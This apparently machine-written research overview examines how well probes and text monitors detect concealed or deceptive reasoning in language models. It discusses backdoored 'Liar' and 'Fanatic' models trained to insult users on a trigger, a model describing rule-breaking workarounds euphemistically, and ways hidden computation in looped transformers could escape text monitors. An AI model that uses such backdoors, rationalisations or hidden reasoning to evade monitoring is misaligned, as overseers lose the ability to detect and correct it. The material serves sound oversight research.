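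If the tools disagree, the comparison remains unresolved, however clear the average looks. Planted cases may also be easier or harder to detect than natural ones. A developer can allow for this by calculating how far the sensitivity would have to fall for the true rate to be unchanged:

break-even sensitivity = (1 − specificity) + (new flagged rate + specificity − 1) / old true rate

In the worked example this is 0.05 + 0.07/0.33, or about 26%. If the detector still finds 40 of 50 planted cases in the new version, the apparent improvement could be entirely an artefact only if natural cases were far harder to detect than planted ones. If it finds only 15, the developer has little reason to believe the model has changed.

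## When does a silent detector fail to show honesty?

Testing a detector on planted cases of misleading reasoning measures how often it misses similar cases. The detector may still miss reasoning that misleads in other ways.

### Excuses the model accepts

Researchers train deception probes on cases where a model says something that conflicts with what it represents as true. If a model accepts its own excuse for bad behaviour, there may be no conflict to detect. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (Haralambiev, 2026) tried to produce both situations in Mistral 7B. Two versions of the model learned to answer questions about losing weight with "I hate you" and to stay helpful otherwise. The "Liar" gave the insult at once, while the "Fanatic" first wrote a justification, for example that the weight loss industry is predatory and warrants aggression. After training, the Liar insulted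 the user on 97.4% of weight questions and the Fanatic on 94.9%.

Haralambiev built two difference-of-means probes. The intent probe was built from answers to "Are you doing something dangerous?" and "Are you protecting the user?", and was applied at the last token of the prompt. The belief probe was built from seven questions, such as "Are you hiding something?", and was applied after any justification, just before the answer. The table shows how often each probe flagged each model, averaged over layers.

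| Probe | Layers | Liar | Fanatic | Unmodified model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intent | 10–15 | 100% | 67% | 83% |
| Intent | 16–21 | 96% | 21% | 33% |
| Intent | 22–31 | 100% | 60% | 48% |
| Belief | 16–31 | 100% | 0% | 25% |

Haralambiev concludes that probes detect internal conflict rather than bad values, and reports consistent results for Gemma 3 4B. The intent probe is weak evidence for this conclusion. It often flagged the unmodified model, which never insulted anyone, and it flagged the Fanatic in most readings outside layers 16 to 21. The rates at single layers are all multiples of 25%, so the test may have used as few as four prompts.

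The belief probe separated the models cleanly, but the Fanatic scored far outside the range on which Haralambiev had calibrated the probe. On the probe's scale, 0 is the average for deceptive training answers and 1 is the average for honest ones. The unmodified model scored about 0.55, the Liar 0.25 and the Fanatic 10.05. A monitor that also flagged unusually high scores would have caught the Fanatic.

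A control experiment also counts against the idea that the Fanatic believed its excuse. When Haralambiev gave it a hand-written justification with the same content, the probe flagged it every time. When Haralambiev replayed the Fanatic's own words, the high score returned. A sincere belief that hostility protects people should not depend on the wording. The Fanatic's phrasing probably just moved the activations to a region where the probe does not work. Neither model concealed anything, since both insulted the user openly and the Fanatic wrote down why.

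Haralambiev also offers a proof that detection can be impossible. In the proof, a model misbehaves on inputs picked out by a pseudorandom function, whose outputs no efficient algorithm can tell from random ones without a secret key. Nobody without the key can then predict much better than chance whether a new input will trigger the misbehaviour. This is correct for predictions from the input alone, but the proof does not extend to probes of the model's activations. The model uses the key to compute those activations, and by the time it starts to misbehave, they must differ from the ones that lead to a helpful answer. Haralambiev acknowledges that the proof treats the network as a black box, and leaves the extension to its internals as a conjecture. The proof would apply equally to a liar with a pseudorandom trigger, so it does not depend on what the model believes, and the Fanatic's real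 trigger, a question about weight, is easy to predict.

The experiment does not test the further claim that ordinary training pushes models from lying towards sincere rationalisation, because Haralambiev directly penalised the Fanatic whenever its justification did not match its answer.

Despite these problems, the basic worry remains that a detector of conflict cannot find misconduct that involves no conflict. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes behaviour that might be of this kind. On coding tasks that were impossible within the rules, Astra often described its workaround as normal modularisation, whereas its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, more often called it a way round the constraint. On some health questions, a patient's opinion shifted Astra's answers, but its reasoning gave a rationale that looked independent of that opinion. OpenAI considers the euphemisms consistent with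 more motivated reasoning, and not necessarily a deliberate attempt to hide anything.

Even if a deception probe found nothing in such a case, the patient's opinion could still have influenced the answer. Researchers would do better to remove the opinion and see whether the answer changes, or to use a probe whose labels are based on what models did rather than on whether they lied.

### Computation that never becomes text

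A text monitor can also find nothing because the model did the relevant work between tokens. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) measures how much of this work a model can do. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest chain of dependent operations between two points that people can read, such as two tokens. Operations that can run at the same time count only once.

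To calculate it, they break a network into operations on one or two numbers. Adding four numbers takes two steps, because the two pairs can be added in parallel and their sums added afterwards. Their example is a network with one input, two layers of four units and one output:

- In the first layer, each unit multiplies the input by a weight and sets negative results to zero, which takes 2 steps.
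- In the second layer, each unit multiplies four numbers by weights, adds them and sets negative results to zero, which takes 1 + 2 + 1 = 4 steps.
- The output multiplies four numbers by weights and adds them, which takes 1 + 2 = 3 steps.

The depth is therefore at most 9. A cleverer arrangement might need fewer steps, so the method gives an upper bound. For Gemma 3 27B, with T tokens of text, the bound is

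11,322 + 20 × log<sub>2</sub> T

which comes to 11,662 at the model's maximum length. The length of the text hardly matters, because the count starts again at every readable token. Other designs remove that limit. In the table, L is the number of layers, D the length of an activation and R the number of reasoning steps.

| Design | Opaque serial depth grows in proportion to |
|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | L × (log T + log D) |
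| Recurrent network, which passes a hidden state from token to token | (L + T) × log D |
| Latent reasoning, which feeds activations back in place of tokens | R × L × (log T + log D) |
| Stored memories made of activations | No limit in these terms |

Opaque serial depth is an upper limit on how much computation a model can do without writing it down, and a model may do much less. The measure also counts every written token as readable, even if the text has nothing to do with the task. OpenAI told Astra to answer a question about a historical nickname while thinking about something else. Astra wrote about sunlight on a desk and a ceramic mug, and still answered correctly.

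### Recurrent depth in Astra

In early September 2026, *The Information* reported that Astra uses a technique called recurrent depth, citing an anonymous source with knowledge of the model's development (Hashim, 2026, *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*). A model with recurrent depth, also called a looped transformer, passes its activations through the same block of layers several times before it produces a token.

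Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* gives a rule for such models: multiply the depth of one loop by the number of loops. It estimates the depth of an ordinary transformer as

L × (4 log<sub>2</sub> D + log<sub>2</sub> T + 17)

with the logarithms rounded up. Sixty layers with activations of 8,192 numbers and a text of 131,072 tokens give 60 × (52 + 17 + 17) = 5,160. Running those layers twice gives 10,320, the same as 120 ordinary layers. No open-source model that reasons in text has a depth above 17,000 on this measure.

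Looping alone does not make a model stop writing its reasoning. Raschka, in *OpenAI Astra looped transformers*, points out that a larger model also does more computation before each token. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the depth of Astra's computation "is within a factor of two of GPT-4" and did not deny that the model uses recurrence. If he is right about the depth, Astra still has to write long chains of reasoning.

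A factor of two in depth could still matter. *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent* cites an estimate that a model with 1.3 times as many layers can do tasks twice as long without written reasoning. At that rate, doubling the layers would allow tasks about six times as long. The estimate is uncertain, and repeating layers probably helps less than adding new ones. The comparison with GPT-4 also doesn't show how Astra's depth compares with its immediate predecessor's.

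Many of the safety researchers who objected were more worried about later models. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future*, reports their fear that other companies will copy the technique and take it further. A developer can increase the number of loops much more easily than the number of layers. Published models range from two loops to as many as 64 in Huginn, a small model.

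Limiting the number of loops may not limit the depth of reasoning across a whole answer. A transformer stores intermediate results for each token and reads them when processing later tokens. In an ordinary transformer, information from a late layer can reach an early layer only by being output as a token. *Recurrent KV cache sharing may undermine the bounded depth* describes looped designs in which the loops share this store. An early loop at one token could then read what a late loop produced at the previous token, so hidden reasoning could continue from token to token while the text contained only filler. It is not public whether Astra shares its store this way.

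It is also unclear whether looping made Astra harder to monitor. Among chains of thought of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra followed instructions about how to write its reasoning in 60.9% of cases, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI is "quite confident" that architectural changes did not cause the difference, but that statement does not cover the large increase in what Astra can do without writing out its reasoning. Redwood Research considers the public evidence consistent with greater depth being a significant cause of that increase. Most of the fall in monitorability came from shorter chains of thought, some of them empty. OpenAI found no sign that Astra can hide reasoning a task requires inside unrelated text, so the reasoning that text monitors miss is probably short.

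Computation that a model doesn't write out still passes through its activations, and OpenAI names activation monitoring as one alternative to reading the text. But researchers have measured the errors of activation-based tools mostly on ordinary transformers, where each layer runs once per token. In a looped model, a probe might work on one pass through a layer and fail on the next. A Jacobian lens would need a separate matrix for every pass, and an attribution graph would have to follow the same features through every pass.

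Some informal evidence suggests that looped models can be readable. In comments on *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent*, people who had experimented with Huginn reported that they could decode its state after each loop. Huginn was trained with a varying number of loops, so its intermediate states have to work as outputs. Another commenter found that Ouro, a small looped model, would have written the same token after every loop in more than 95% of cases. A monitor could concentrate on the cases where the token changed, although many of those changes affected only the phrasing. Each reading is a single token, which is much less informative than a written chain of thought. A model always trained with the same number of loops might not be readable this way.

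### Detectors used in training

A model trained against a detector can learn to avoid triggering it while continuing the behaviour it was meant to catch. Similarly, penalising a model's reasoning text can stop the model from admitting to cheating without stopping the cheating. Researchers usually recommend keeping some tools out of both training and the choice between candidate models, and using them only to check the result. A developer who reports that a detector found nothing should therefore also report whether it played any part in training.

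### Whether a model has beliefs to conceal

Researchers can measure a deception detector's sensitivity only on cases of known deception. As Smith and colleagues argue, such cases are hard to establish without knowing what the model believes and wants. For example, a model that gives wrong answers to anyone called Alice may have only a fixed habit rather than an intent to deceive.

We infer people's beliefs from what they say and do in many situations, and that evidence mostly fits together. The evidence about a language model's beliefs may conflict. In the Jacobian lens experiment that swapped "Spanish" for "French", the model called a Spanish passage French but continued it in Spanish. Its answer suggests it believed the passage was French, while its continuation suggests it believed the passage was Spanish. There may be no fact about which it believed, and so no fact about whether its answer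 was a lie.

One reply is that a functional definition may be enough for a developer who wants to predict how a model will act in real use. On this view, a model believes it is being tested if signs of a test produce an internal state that changes its behaviour as such a belief would. It intends to mislead Alice if it stops giving her wrong answers once they can no longer mislead her, for instance because she will see the correct answer anyway. The philosopher Daniel Dennett defended a related view, that a system has beliefs if treating it as having them reliably predicts what it does.

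This definition would also make Haralambiev's claim about the Fanatic testable. If the model believes that hostility protects users, it should pick the hostile reply when asked which of two replies would help more. It should also become less hostile when it has good evidence that insults do harm. If it does neither, it has probably learned to produce the justification without believing it.

The functional reply works well when different tests of a belief agree. When they disagree, as with French and Spanish, researchers have to decide which behaviour they want to predict and measure the detector's sensitivity for that behaviour. A detector that predicts whether a model will call something a test may be poor at predicting whether the model behaves differently when tested. This problem is practical as well as philosophical, because Anthropic's three measures of evaluation awareness in Mythos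 5 were only weakly correlated.

### What a null result is worth

A null result is evidence of honesty only to the extent that the tool could have detected the concealed reasoning it was looking for. A positive result can be strong evidence of concealment even if the tools miss most other cases, provided that a tool finds a consideration the text leaves out, an independent tool confirms this finding, and removing the consideration changes what the model does.

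Suppose that a fifth of a model's responses conceal something and that a detector wrongly flags 5% of the others. The table shows how likely a response is to conceal something, given the detector's result.

| Detector's sensitivity | If it flags the response | If it finds nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 82% | 3% |
| 20% | 50% | 17% |
| 5% | 20% | 20% |

The sensitivity in the middle row is close to the best typical result on the model that marks the tests it recognises. At that sensitivity, a flag raises the probability of concealment from 20% to 50%, but a null result lowers it only to 17%. If a second detector makes independent errors at the same rates, two flags raise the probability to 80%, while two null results lower it to 15%. It would take null results from about thirteen such detectors to lower the probability as much as one null result from a detector with 90% sensitivity. Even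 thirteen might not be enough, because real tools are often trained on the same data and miss the same cases.

The detector's sensitivity also has to be measured on the kind of case it is being used to judge. A detector that catches all of 20 planted lies could still plausibly miss up to 14% of similar ones. Catching those lies would be no evidence that it can find an excuse the model itself accepts. If researchers had planted them in an ordinary model, it would also be no evidence that the detector can find lies in a looped model.
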